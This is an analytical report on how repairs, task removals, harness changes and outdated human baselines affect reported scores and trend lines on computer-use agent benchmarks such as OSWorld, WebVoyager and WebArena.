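PC Agent-E scored 27.9% on the original benchmark and 36.0% on V2, a rise of 8.1 points. Removing 13 tasks can't account for most of that rise. A score of 27.9% on the original 154 tasks is about 43 passes. If the agent had failed all 13 of the removed tasks, its score on the other 141 would be 30.5%, or 2.6 points higher. But if the 13 were the infeasible tasks and the agent passed them at the same rate as on OSWorld, removing them would have lowered its score to about 25%, and the other changes would have to account for a rise of 11 points.

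Scores also moved in different directions for different kinds of task. On browser tasks, PC Agent-E rose from 33.1% to about 56%, perhaps because V2 detects unstable network connections before a task begins. On system tasks it fell from 70.6% to 50.0%, which is harder to explain. With only about 150 tasks and one agent, chance could account for much of this, since two runs of this size can differ by nearly 11 points by the same worst-case calculation used for the OSWorld pairs.

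### WebVoyager and its private repairs

WebVoyager's 643 tasks use live websites, and many of the tasks went out of date. Akkil and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators haven't actively maintained it, so each company that wanted a score updated it and decided for itself which tasks to drop.

Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source web agent, removed 55 of the benchmark's 643 tasks and moved the dates in many others forward by a year. *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, by Zunic, a co-founder of the company, reports a success rate of 89.1% on the revised benchmark. It gives the number of remaining tasks as 586, but 643 minus 55 is 588. Some of the removals sound reasonable, such as tasks that asked for prices Apple no longer showed, but Akkil and colleagues argue that many of the 55 were merely difficult.

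Skyvern, another maker of web agents, removed only eight tasks and scored 85.85%. One of the eight asked when Apple's Vision Pro headset would be released, but the headset was already on sale by 2025. Skyvern also updated old flight and hotel dates, and it published its modified tasks along with every run. It called the changes minor, but Akkil and colleagues concluded that they had made many tasks easier. In one task, Skyvern changed a request for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, so the agent no longer has to search through pages of results.

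(Browser Use had trouble with the cookies too. Among its examples of impossible tasks, Zunic mentions that there are no recipes for chocolate chip cookies.)

OpenAI removed 35 WebVoyager tasks that it considered broken. It warned in a technical note that results on the benchmark may not be comparable, because developers had tested at different times and removed different tasks. OpenAI's public announcement, *Computer Using Agent*, has a table that lists the company's 87.0% next to 87.0% for the best previous web agent. The previous score may well be Agent Kura's, in which case the two agents were tested on different sets of tasks. Steel.dev, a browser-infrastructure company that runs a WebVoyager leaderboard, lists Agent Kura at 87.0% on 602 tasks.

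The last column of this table gives a harsh comparison of these scores. It counts every removed task as a failure by dividing each agent's passes by 643.

| Agent | Tasks removed | Reported score (%) | Score if removed tasks count as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89.1 | 81.5 |
| Agent Kura | 41 | 87.0 | 81.5 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 35 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.85 | 84.8 |
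| Convergence's Proxy | 3 | 82 | 81.6 |
| Agent-E | 0 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Skyvern moves from fourth place to first, and the 7-point spread among the top five shrinks to about 3 points. The last column is a lower limit because it counts agents as failing even impossible tasks, such as finding the future release date of a product already on sale. It also doesn't adjust for rewritten tasks, so Skyvern is still scored on its easier version of the cookie recipe task. But each agent's true success rate on the old list, with the same marking, must lie between the two columns, and these ranges overlap so much that the published order of the top five means very little.

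Removing tasks doesn't explain most of the rise on WebVoyager. The benchmark's own agent scored 57% in 2024 and Browser Use scored 89.1%, but the removed tasks can account for at most about 8 of the 32 points between them. The marking may account for more, because Browser Use's staff reviewed only the runs that the AI judge had failed or was unsure about, which was almost certain to raise the score.

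Leaderboards still rank scores from different sets of tasks together. In October 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard was an agent using Claude Fable 5 that passed 610 of 615 tasks. The entry mentions excluding four tasks that had become impossible, but 615 is 28 fewer than the full 643. Another entry's score of 86.2% comes from a subset of 30 tasks that the developer ran eight times.

### A standard version, and Operator's lower score

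Akkil and colleagues, most of whom work at Emergence AI, published a standardised version of the benchmark in March 2026. The company also makes Agent-E, so it competes with the agents in the table. Two people reviewed all 643 original tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates that had passed or soon would. Developers had updated these dates in different ways. Agent-E's developers, for example, added eight months to each. The choice of date affects how hard a task is, because on many booking sites an agent has to click through the calendar month by month.

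In Emergence WebVoyager, a script fills in the dates just before the test. A task that asked for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024 now asks for a stay that begins 20 days after the test date. Another task asks for locksmiths open at 10am instead of ones that are "open now". Each instruction also names the website the agent must use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.

The new version has 535 tasks, with 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 for search engines. Akkil and colleagues dropped tasks that hardly required a browser, such as finding the men's 100m world record, which a language model may have memorized. They estimate that about 15% of the original tasks were this easy. One added task is to find a press release on Adobe's quarterly results and report the company's earnings target for the next quarter.

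Operator scored 68.6% on this version, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had published. Its success rate varied widely by site. It passed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

The tasks that OpenAI left out explain at most 4.7 points of the 18-point difference, since counting all 35 as failures lowers its 87% to 82.3%. Dropping the easy tasks doesn't explain much either. If Operator had passed every one of that 15%, its score on the rest would be about 85%. Other differences include the harder new tasks, the rule about websites, any changes to the websites between the two tests, and the marking, which was done by GPT-4o for OpenAI and by people for Akkil and colleagues. The 68.6% is therefore a score on a different and probably harder test, and shouldn't be read as the 87% with the inflation removed.

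### When a task no longer exists

Developers have a good reason to remove expired tasks. A question about when the Vision Pro will be released has no valid answer once it is out, so a benchmark that keeps the question penalises every agent tested after the release compared with those tested before it.

Removing tasks that no longer work can keep a comparison over time fair, as repairing them can. If 55 WebVoyager tasks of average difficulty stopped working, a later agent that can do 80% of working tasks would score about 73% on the full list but 80% on the remaining 588.

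That defence holds only if the tasks really are impossible. A developer that looks for impossible tasks among its own agent's failures will find some, but it will also find tasks that are just very hard, and it has an incentive to count those as impossible too. The cookie recipe shows how easily a very hard task can be mistaken for an impossible one.

It also depends on the tasks that no longer work being about as hard as the others. Tasks that expire are often ones with dates, such as hotel and flight bookings, and Booking.com was the worst site for both Operator and Browser Use. Deleting expired bookings, even for good reasons, is therefore likely to make the test easier. Updating the dates, as most of these developers did, avoids this problem, provided they choose the new dates in the same way.

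Akkil and colleagues recommend officially removing a dead task for everyone, then recalculating all earlier scores without it. This requires no new test runs, only a record of which tasks each agent passed. Skyvern published its full results, so anyone could recalculate its score on a shorter task list, but an agent can't be rescored if only its overall percentage is available.

A maintainer can instead replace each task that no longer works. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 live web tasks, and promised to replace any that expire with new ones of similar difficulty. They will probably have to replace many, since 47% of the 650 tasks they checked from Mind2Web, the older collection they drew on, were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

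*An Illusion of Progress? Assessing the Current State of Web Agents* measures a task's difficulty by how many steps a person needs: up to five is easy, six to ten is medium, and eleven or more is hard. A very simple agent built for the paper, which only types a query into Google and opens one of the results, passed nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. If 30 hard tasks in the 300-task benchmark expired and easy ones replaced them, this agent's score would rise by almost 5 points. Choosing replacements that need the same number of steps as the expired tasks should prevent most of that rise. But two tasks with the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty, since some websites are much more awkward to use than others.

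(The same simple agent passed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, so replacing one benchmark with the other would more than halve its score.)

### How WebArena became WebArena-Lite

*VisualAgentBench* (2024), a collection of tests for agents that work from images, includes WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. WebArena-Lite has 165 of the original 812 tasks, each from a different template, and some of them were corrected after they were chosen. It leaves out all tasks that involve more than one website, to make testing simpler. Expiry had little to do with the choice of tasks.

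The omitted tasks weren't faulty. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent must look up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map site, and write the route into a file on the code-hosting site. An agent can go wrong at several points in a task like that, so leaving such tasks out has probably made the test easier.

Taking one task per template also changes how much each template contributes to the success rate. In the full WebArena, a template's weight is proportional to its number of tasks. In WebArena-Lite, 165 of the 241 templates have equal weight and the other 76 are left out.

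*VisualAgentBench* gives the number of corrected tasks as 30 in one place and 39 in another, and its list contains 38. On any of these counts, the developers changed roughly a fifth of the 165 tasks. Some corrections replace a wrong answer. The customer with the fifth most orders is now Matt Baker instead of Jane Doe, and the drive from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia now takes 8 hours 33 minutes instead of 5 hours 47 minutes. The walk from MIT to Harvard followed by the drive to Boston's airport now takes 64 minutes instead of 63. In eight tasks, a reply no longer has to match the reference answer exactly.

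A few corrections change whether the correct answer to a task is "N/A". One task asks what customers dislike about a certain fleece. Its answer used to mention the quality of the material and is now "N/A". Another asks for a summary of the reviews of an Amazon Echo Dot, and its answer used to be "N/A" but no longer is. An agent that gives up on both tasks used to pass only the Echo Dot task and now passes only the fleece task.

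Later researchers have tended to treat WebArena-Lite as a better WebArena. *WebATLAS* (2025), which describes a web agent with a memory of past attempts, uses it for that reason, citing the 78% human success rate on the original tasks as evidence that many of them are impossible. That overstates the case, since people also fail tasks by making mistakes. The human review in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* found faults in the smaller set too.

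A WebArena-Lite score therefore can't serve as the next point in a series of WebArena scores. The two differ in their selection of tasks, in the weight of each template and in about a fifth of the answers or marking rules. Even if the developers had drawn 165 uncorrected tasks at random, an agent that passes half of WebArena could have scored up to about 7 points more or less on the sample, just by the luck of the draw. (WebArena Verified Hard, which keeps mainly difficult tasks, would be off in a more predictable direction.)

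*VisualAgentBench* also provided 1,186 example runs for training agents on WebArena's websites. An agent trained on these runs is tested on sites it was trained on, whereas GPT-4 had no such training when Zhou and colleagues measured its 14.41% success rate on the full WebArena. A rise from that score to a trained agent's score on WebArena-Lite would combine the effects of better agents, training on the same sites and a different set of tasks.

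## How much of the OSWorld rise, and of the gap closed to humans, comes from repairs

In April 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of OSWorld's tasks, and in July 2026 the best one completed about 90%. XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark between those dates, so some of the 78-point rise may have come from the repairs. Keeping the two versions' scores in separate columns makes it possible to work out how much.

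### The best scores on each version

The April 2024 score comes from Xie and colleagues. The other scores on the original OSWorld appear in the GTA1 paper, and the scores on OSWorld-Verified come from Yutori's copy of the official table, which ends in early August 2026.

| Date | Agent | Step limit | Original OSWorld (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, reading a text description of the screen | 15 | 12.2 | – |
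| January 2025 | OpenAI's computer-using agent | 200 | 38.1 | – |
| July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | 100 | 45.2 | 53.1 |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 150 | – | 60.8 |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 100 | – | 69.9 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 100 | – | 72.6 |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | – | 74.5 |
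| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | – | 80.4 |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | – | 83.6 |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 100 | – | 90.2 |

Developers' own results on the repaired version are close to the official ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports 72.5% for that model, compared with 72.1% on the official table, and 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 62.9%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 87.6% for an agent that Alibaba's Qwen team built with XLANG Lab, which also maintains the benchmark.

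### Dividing the rise into three parts

GTA1 has the highest score in the original column and also led the repaired version on its first day, so the change of version compares one agent with itself. The total rise of 78.0 points divides as follows:

- 33.0 points on the original OSWorld, from GPT-4 to GTA1
- 7.9 points at the change of version, with GTA1 on both sides
- 37.1 points on OSWorld-Verified, from GTA1 to the Intelligence-Indeed Agent

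The July 2025 revision can't have caused the 33.0 points, which agents gained before it, or the 37.1 points, which they gained after it. It can only have contributed to the 7.9 points in between, about a tenth of the total. (If some other agent beat 45.2% on the original before the repair, the first part is larger and the jump is smaller.)

Even those 7.9 points may not all come from the repairs, because the machines and probably the testers changed too. The scores of the other three agents in the GTA1 paper's comparison changed by −0.7 to +4.4 points. The official table provides three more pairs.

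*OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original OSWorld with 100 steps. XLANG Lab tested it on the repaired version with the same step limit and got 35.6%, a gain of 7.6 points. Jedi-7B, with GPT-4o as its planner, gained only 2.3 points on the repaired version, rising from 27.0% to 29.3%. When the lab replaced GPT-4o with o3 on that version, the score rose another 21.7 points, so the better planner mattered far more for Jedi-7B than the new version did.

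The score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell instead, from 38.1% to 30.5%. OpenAI had allowed it 200 steps and used its own software, whereas XLANG Lab allowed 100 and had to write a substitute. Unless the repairs made the tasks harder for this agent, these differences lowered its score by at least 7.6 points, which is as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained.

Excluding OpenAI's agent, the six agents with the same step limit on both versions gained 3.7 points on average, about 5% of the total rise from 12% to 90%. This figure is rough, but it suggests that the July repairs did not produce a large part of the rise.

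### Why the length of the comparison matters

To work out how much a trend line exaggerates progress, we need to know what the earlier agent would have scored on the repaired tasks, because the jump at the repair doesn't measure the exaggeration directly.

Suppose 10% of the original tasks were broken and the repair fixed all of them. An agent improves from 55% to 60% on working tasks, and the repair happens between its two tests. Its benchmark score rises from 49.5% to 60%, a gain of 10.5 points. Only 5 of those points come from improvement in the agent, so the repair accounts for slightly more than half of the gain.

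Now suppose that agents improve from 15% to 70% on working tasks while the same repair is made. The benchmark score rises from 13.5% to 70%, so the apparent gain is 56.5 points and the real gain is 55. The repair accounts for only 1.5 points, less than 3% of the apparent gain.

The error is small because the early agent would have failed most of the broken tasks even if they had worked. Under the simple model from the same-agent comparisons, repairs exaggerate the gain by 10% of the early agent's score on working tasks, however good the later agent is. A long comparison usually starts from a weak agent and covers a bigger gain, so repairs account for a much smaller share of that gain.

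The table applies this to the actual scores, again assuming that the repair fixed 10% of the tasks.

| Comparison | Apparent gain (points) | Exaggeration (points) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (April 2024) to Intelligence-Indeed (July 2026) | 78.0 | 1.4 | 2% |
| OpenAI's agent (January 2025) to Agent S3 (October 2025) | 31.8 | 4.2 | 13% |
| GTA1 on the original (July 2025) to CoAct-1 (August 2025) | 15.6 | 5.0 | 32% |

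The shortest comparison is between the best scores of July and August 2025, where CoAct-1's score is 15.6 points above GTA1's old one. GTA1's measured score rose 7.9 points when it moved to the new version of OSWorld, which is half of that difference. Treating all 15.6 points as improvement in agents would therefore overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

The repairs distort claims about longer periods much less. Anthropic writes that, since October 2024, OSWorld scores "have gone from the teens to the low 70s". The early scores come from the original version and the later ones from the repaired version, but fixing a tenth of the tasks would add only about two points to a score in the teens.

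These calculations treat the repaired version as the proper test. Measuring progress on the original tasks, faults included, would mean lowering the later scores instead. With a tenth of the tasks broken, the 90.2% would fall by about 9 points, and the rise from 2024 would be about 69 points instead of 78. This correction is larger, but few people would want to measure agents on tasks that can't be done.

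Nobody seems to have run the 2024 agents on the repaired tasks, so the 1.4 points are an estimate. The nearest substitute is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about as weak as GPT-4 was. Tests by He and colleagues in 2025 put it at 11.1%, mostly because it readily declared tasks impossible. Yutori's copy of the official table lists it at 5.0% with 100 steps. The harness probably explains most of that 6.1-point drop, which would hide a repair effect of one or two points.

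### Edits after July 2025

Some of the 37.1-point gain on OSWorld-Verified may also come from repairs, because XLANG Lab kept editing the tasks after July 2025. By Epoch AI's count, those edits changed about 10% of the instructions.

There is some indirect evidence that later edits may have affected scores. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks invalid in late 2025. If no agent could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 90%, and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which scored 90.2%, would have had to pass practically every other task. More likely, the lab has fixed some of the faults since Epoch AI's review, or agents can pass some of the faulty tasks anyway, as they can with the car-rental and zoom tasks.

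We can put a rough upper limit on the effect of repairs. If 10% of the tasks were impossible when GTA1 scored 53.1%, and the lab had fixed all of them by July 2026, GTA1 would have scored 59.0% on the later version, and repairs would account for 5.9 of the 37.1 points. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the faults that Epoch AI counted made tasks easier, and because changes to websites have presumably continued to break tasks.

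Two rounds of repairs still wouldn't change the long trend much. If each round had fixed a tenth of the tasks, GPT-4's 12.2% would become 15.1%, and the joined line would exaggerate the 78-point rise since 2024 by 2.9 points.

Rerunning GTA1 with o3 on the current files would give a better answer than this arithmetic. If it still scored about 53%, the later edits would have had little effect.

### Websites that broke before the repair

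Website changes after April 2024 lowered later agents' scores but not those of the first agents. The 33.0-point gain on the original version therefore understates the improvement, and part of the jump in July 2025 only restored points lost to those changes.

Zhu and colleagues counted 13 broken Chrome tasks. An agent that passes 53.1% of working tasks would probably pass about seven of these if they were repaired, which would add 1.9 points to its score on the full benchmark. If GTA1 lost those tasks to website changes and the repair returned them, about 1.9 of its 7.9 points reflect ability that the broken tasks had kept from being measured. The 2024 agents never lost those points, so returning them to GTA1 doesn't exaggerate progress since 2024.

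### Changes in how developers ran the tests

Changes of harness obscure how much the underlying models improved more than repairs do. GPT-4 was limited to 15 steps in 2024, while most of the later record-holders were allowed 100. According to Yutori's table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, a difference of 20 points on the same version of the benchmark.

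Some developers also let their agent try each task several times and then pick the best attempt. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt and 69.9% with ten. Frameworks can also raise scores. *OSWorld-Human* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% with 100 steps, and that three weeks later the Agent S2 framework scored 34.5% using the same model and only 50 steps.

Holding some of these things fixed still leaves most of the rise, however. Among agents limited to 15 steps, the best score was 12.2% in April 2024, 42.4% when the repaired version came out and 64.2% in November 2025. (A step isn't always the same amount of work, because Xie and colleagues allowed agents to put loops and several actions into one line of code.)

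The official table also lists single models that work from screenshots, without coding tools, a text description of the screen or repeated attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% under these conditions with 100 steps in July 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026. This 44.6-point gain is larger than the 37.1-point gain by the best agents of any kind over about the same period. So coding tools and repeated attempts can't be the reason scores kept rising.

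### How people scored 72% on OSWorld

Developers often compare agents with OSWorld's human score of 72.36%. Repairs affect this comparison much more than they affect the long-term rise in agents' scores. People could do most of the tasks, so each broken task was likely to lower the human score.

Xie and colleagues gave every task to college students majoring in computer science. The students had basic software skills, but they hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. The researchers recorded how long each task took and whether the student completed it correctly. The median time was 111.94 seconds, but many tasks took 15 minutes or longer. The students' score of 72.36% corresponds to 267 of the 369 tasks, so it seems to represent one attempt at each.

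The students did about equally well on every kind of task, from 70.5% on a group that included web browsing and email to 75.0% on operating-system tasks. GPT-4's scores in its best run varied much more, from 3% on tasks that involved several programs to 27% on those in VS Code and GIMP.

The human score comes from an earlier version than the one XLANG Lab repaired in 2025. Xie and colleagues were still fixing faulty tasks while the students were working on them, and they don't say whether anyone repeated a task after it was fixed. Some of the 267 passes and 102 failures may therefore come from tasks that changed before the benchmark was released.

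The OSWorld paper doesn't analyse why the students failed some tasks. Epoch AI assumes that the reasons included vague instructions, invalid tasks and a lack of motivation. Since the students completed 72% of the tasks, Epoch AI also infers that ambiguity affects at most 28%. That doesn't quite follow, because a student can guess correctly what an ambiguous instruction means.

### Comparing the old human score with new agent scores

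When XLANG Lab released the repaired version, it wrote that the best systems had reached "84.4% of human capability". The lab divided CoAct-1's 60.76% on the repaired test by the human score of about 72%, but that human score came from students who had taken the old test.

GTA1 scored 27.2 points below the students on the original OSWorld. Its score on OSWorld-Verified was only 19.3 points below the students' score on the original version. Mixing the versions this way shrank the measured gap by about 8 points, though the agent was no better and no people had been retested. If the students would also have scored 8 points higher on the repaired version, the gap would have stayed the same.

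Other researchers have since made the same comparison. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) compares the 72.36% with agent scores above 85% on OSWorld-Verified and concludes that agents have passed the human baseline. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents work, notes that several model developers have reported scores above the human level. The gentic.news tracking page calls 72.4% the "human-expert baseline", although the students who set it were new to the software.

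An agent first passed the old human score on the official table in December 2025, when Agent S3 reached 72.6%, a lead of about one task out of 369. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and chose among them, while the students apparently had one. With a single attempt per task and Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0%.

### Has anyone tested people again?

Apparently no one has remeasured the human success rate on OSWorld, which was 72.36% in 2024. *OS-Omni* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering five operating systems, still cited that figure in November 2026, and so does OSWorld's official project page. Two projects since OSWorld had people do the tasks, but neither produced a new success rate.

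For *OSWorld-Human*, two computer science graduate students worked out how to do all 369 tasks and got a passing score on each. Their scores don't measure how well people do unaided, because the students could read the forum answers and tutorials that many tasks came from, and they compared their work with the benchmark's reference files. The scores also don't show that every task was sound. The median-price task has a wrong stored answer, and someone who can see that answer can copy it and pass.

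*Work2Skill* (2026) recorded people completing 286 OSWorld-Verified tasks so that agents could learn from the recordings. Those tasks are 77.5% of the benchmark's 369, but that percentage isn't a human score, because the researchers left out infeasible tasks beforehand and discarded recordings in which the demonstrator got the wrong result.

### How far repairs could raise the human score

Since nobody has repeated the test, we can only estimate what the students would have scored on the repaired version. For the simplest estimate, we can assume that 10% of the tasks were broken for them and that the July 2025 revision fixed all of those tasks. Their score would then rise from 72.4% to 80.4%. The same repair would have added only 1.4 points to GPT-4's score, because GPT-4 could do so few of the tasks.

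A lower estimate uses Dong and colleagues' audit, which found that 17.5% of the agents' recorded failures were wrongly scored. If the same share of the students' failures was wrongly scored, their corrected score would be 77.2%. This assumes that faults affected people in 2024 as much as they affected agents on the repaired version, but they may have affected people more or less.

A higher estimate of the human score, 85.0%, assumes that the new version would have raised it in the same proportion as GTA1's. This estimate is probably too high, because GTA1 was also tested on different machines.

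The table shows when an agent on the official table first passed each of these figures.

| Assumption about the human score | Human score (%) | First agent above it |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.4 | Agent S3, December 2025 |
| Same share of wrong failures as in Dong and colleagues' audit | 77.2 | OpenAPA, April 2026 |
| 10% of tasks broken, then fixed | 80.4 | Pointer Agent, May 2026 |
| Same proportional gain as GTA1 | 85.0 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, July 2026 |

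Repairs could therefore have moved the date by about seven months, but the best agents have now passed even the highest of these estimates. The students would match the 90.2% of July 2026 only if about 20% of the tasks were broken when they took the test and the repair fixed all of them. That is possible, but 20% is twice the error rate that Epoch AI later found.

The lower estimates seem preferable because many of the repairs were for websites that had changed since 2024, and the students' results suggest that these sites still worked when they were tested. The students passed 55 of the 78 tasks in the group that included Chrome. If the 13 Chrome tasks that Zhu and colleagues found broken had already been broken, and the students had passed the other 65 at their usual rate, they would have passed only about 47. Chance could explain part of that difference, but it looks as if repairing the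 websites would have raised the students' score very little.

Vague instructions and overly strict checkers were there from the start and would have affected people as well as agents. There is too little data to support an estimate, but a corrected human score in the high 70s or low 80s fits the evidence better than 72% or 90%.

Even if agents passed a corrected version of this score, they wouldn't necessarily be better than people who know the software. The students had never seen programs such as GIMP before, whereas *Qwen-CUA* trained its agent on about 40,000 computer tasks with automatic checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students' score, but Anthropic wrote at its launch that the model "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers". Nobody has measured how experienced users would do on OSWorld.

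### The human scores on WebArena

WebArena has two human scores that differ by almost 10 points. Zhou and colleagues gave five computer science graduate students 170 tasks, each from a different template, and the students completed 78.24%. They did worse on tasks that asked for information (74.68%) than on the others (81.32%). Xie and colleagues later gave 100 WebArena tasks to people under the same conditions as their OSWorld test, and those people completed 88%. No repair came between the two tests, so the choice of people and tasks can matter as much as a revision of the benchmark.

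Miyai and colleagues found that about a fifth of WebArena's tasks were faulty. If the graduate students had failed all of those tasks, they would have passed about 97% of the sound ones. But Zhou and colleagues looked at the students' recordings and attributed half of the failures to misread instructions or unfinished work, such as giving the distance of a journey when the task asked for the travel time. Better checkers wouldn't turn those failures into passes, so even if the benchmark caused all the other failures, the students' corrected score would be about 89%.

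## Whether scores from different versions can be joined into one trend line

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it published a chart of its Sonnet models' OSWorld scores over sixteen months and called the gains "steady" in the main text. The line joins scores from two versions of the benchmark. Anthropic explains in a note to the chart that the scores for models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from the original OSWorld and the later ones are from OSWorld-Verified.

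With the note, a reader can see where the chart switches from one version's scores to the other's. But each model on the chart has a score on only one version, so the reader can't tell how much of the rise at that point comes from the change of test.

Some press coverage left out the note. TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* gives the rise as 14.9% to 72.5%, as if all the scores came from the same version of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.6 points higher on the repaired version than on the original. If that difference is typical, about 50 of the 57.6 points would remain after adjusting for the change in version, which is still rapid improvement.

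### Other lines that join the versions

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, plots OSWorld scores as a single line ending at 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. Its OSWorld section doesn't mention the benchmark's revision. According to the notes on Steel.dev's OSWorld leaderboard, the 66.3% comes from OSWorld-Verified. The human score on the same chart, 72.35%, comes from the original OSWorld.

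The start of the line is uncertain too. In the text, accuracy rises from roughly 12%, but Stanford HAI's web summary starts the line at about 5%. That 7-point difference is nearly as large as GTA1's gain from the switch to the repaired version.

The rise then became faster in the retelling. Compare the Cloud's *AI agent task success jumps from 12% to 66% in a year* cites the AI Index, but about 19 months separate GPT-4's 12% in April 2024 from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. (The AI Index invites this mistake by reporting the rise in a passage about what agents achieved in 2025.)

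The AI Index took its OSWorld data from Epoch AI's benchmark pages. Epoch AI's description of OSWorld there covers the tasks and scoring but not the versions, although its review of the benchmark warns that comparisons over time are of "uncertain value". OSWorld 2.0, however, has its own page and chart, and Epoch AI's downloadable data include each run's step budget, reasoning setting and tool setting. Epoch AI probably treats the two revisions differently because XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 as a new benchmark but called OSWorld-Verified an "in-place upgrade" and left it at the same address.

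Steel.dev ranks scores from both versions in one table, with notes on where they came from. Careful readers can tell from the notes that the table also combines Anthropic scores from two harnesses. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its harness included a fix to the tool for zooming in on the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% at launch and 78.5% with the revised harness. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 81.2% with the revised harness.

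The newer model scored 2.7 points higher than the older one when both were tested with the same harness, but their launch scores differ by 8.7 points. Readers can make the same-harness comparison only because Anthropic retested the older model.

### Forecasts that depended on the version

AI 2027, a scenario of future AI progress published in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. The forecast could only have referred to the original version, because the benchmark had not yet been repaired.

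The best score in August 2025 was CoAct-1's 60.8% on the repaired version, so the forecast score was not reached on time, even on the version that gives higher scores. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post that graded the scenario's predictions, reports that a new high score "soundly" beat the projection about a month late. That score was most likely Agent S3's 69.9% on OSWorld-Verified.

Agent S3 scored 69.9% on the new version, and whether that beats the forecast of 65% on the old one depends on which other agent's change in score is used to convert it. GTA1 scored 7.9 points higher on the new version, and subtracting that gives Agent S3 62.0%, which is short of the forecast. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 0.7 points lower, and adding that gives 70.6%. So the forecast was either met a month late or still unmet in October.

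A larger forecasting exercise had the same problem. *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* opened on Metaculus in December 2024 as part of a survey about AI progress in 2025. The title says only "OSWorld" because there was only one version at the time. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%, the median forecast was 60%, and the question resolved at 72.6%.

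That last score matches Agent S3's on OSWorld-Verified in December 2025. It is 12.6 points above the median forecast, or 4.7 points above after subtracting GTA1's 7.9-point gain. Either way, agents improved faster than the median respondent expected. But Agent S3 had ten attempts at each task. With one attempt, it scored 66.0%. Subtracting GTA1's gain lowers that to 58.1%, slightly below the forecast.

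The 11 people who had forecast on Metaculus by mid-June 2025 did so before the repaired version existed. Their median of 72.3% was only 0.3 points below the 72.6%, but it might well have been about 8 points too high if the question had resolved on the original tasks.

(A fixed version doesn't settle every dispute. AI 2027 also made a forecast about SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on it in August 2025, while AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the same model 74.5%. The higher score probably allows several attempts per task.)

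### Rerunning old agents on the new version

The most direct way to link two versions is to run the same agents on both and use the differences in their scores to convert other agents' scores. This assumes that the agents and their harnesses haven't changed between runs, and that the repair affects these agents' scores as it would affect others'.

Joining scores can go wrong even when both assumptions hold, as the made-up benchmark with ten broken tasks out of 100 shows. The repair raised the weak agent's score from 18% to 20% and the strong agent's from 54% to 60%. If a third agent is tested only after the repair and scores 80%, its score on the old version has to be estimated.

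- Using the weak agent's difference of 2 points, the answer is 78%.
- Using the strong agent's difference of 6 points, it is 74%.
- The correct answer is 72%, because the agent would have passed 80% of the 90 working tasks and none of the broken ones.

A constant offset gives the wrong answer because the repair changes scores more for stronger agents. The third agent is stronger than both agents used to measure the effect, so the offset from either one is too small for it.

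Using both agents solves the problem, because two agents of different ability show whether the offset between versions changes, while one agent gives only the offset. The strong agent scores 40 points higher than the weak one on the new version and 36 points higher on the old, or 0.9 old points for each new point. The third agent scores 20 points above the strong one on the new version, so its old score should be 54 + 0.9 × 20 = 72%.

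Real scores are harder to join. Here are the scores of two agents that well-known companies released in early 2025, each with the same step limit on both versions. The score for OpenAI's agent on the original version comes from Steel.dev, which took it from the Agent S2 paper. The scores on the repaired version come from Yutori's copy of the official table.

| Agent | Step limit | Original OSWorld (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) | Difference (points) |
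|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0 | 35.6 | +7.6 |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 50 | 32.6 | 31.3 | −1.3 |

The two agents rank in opposite orders on the original and repaired versions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the link, a score of 40% on the original converts to 47.6% on the repaired version. With OpenAI's agent as the link, it converts to 38.7%. A straight line through both agents' pairs of scores slopes downwards, so it absurdly converts 40% to about 24%. The agents are so close in ability that differences in harness, tester and luck outweigh any trend between them. A conversion should therefore use at least two agents that are far apart in ability.

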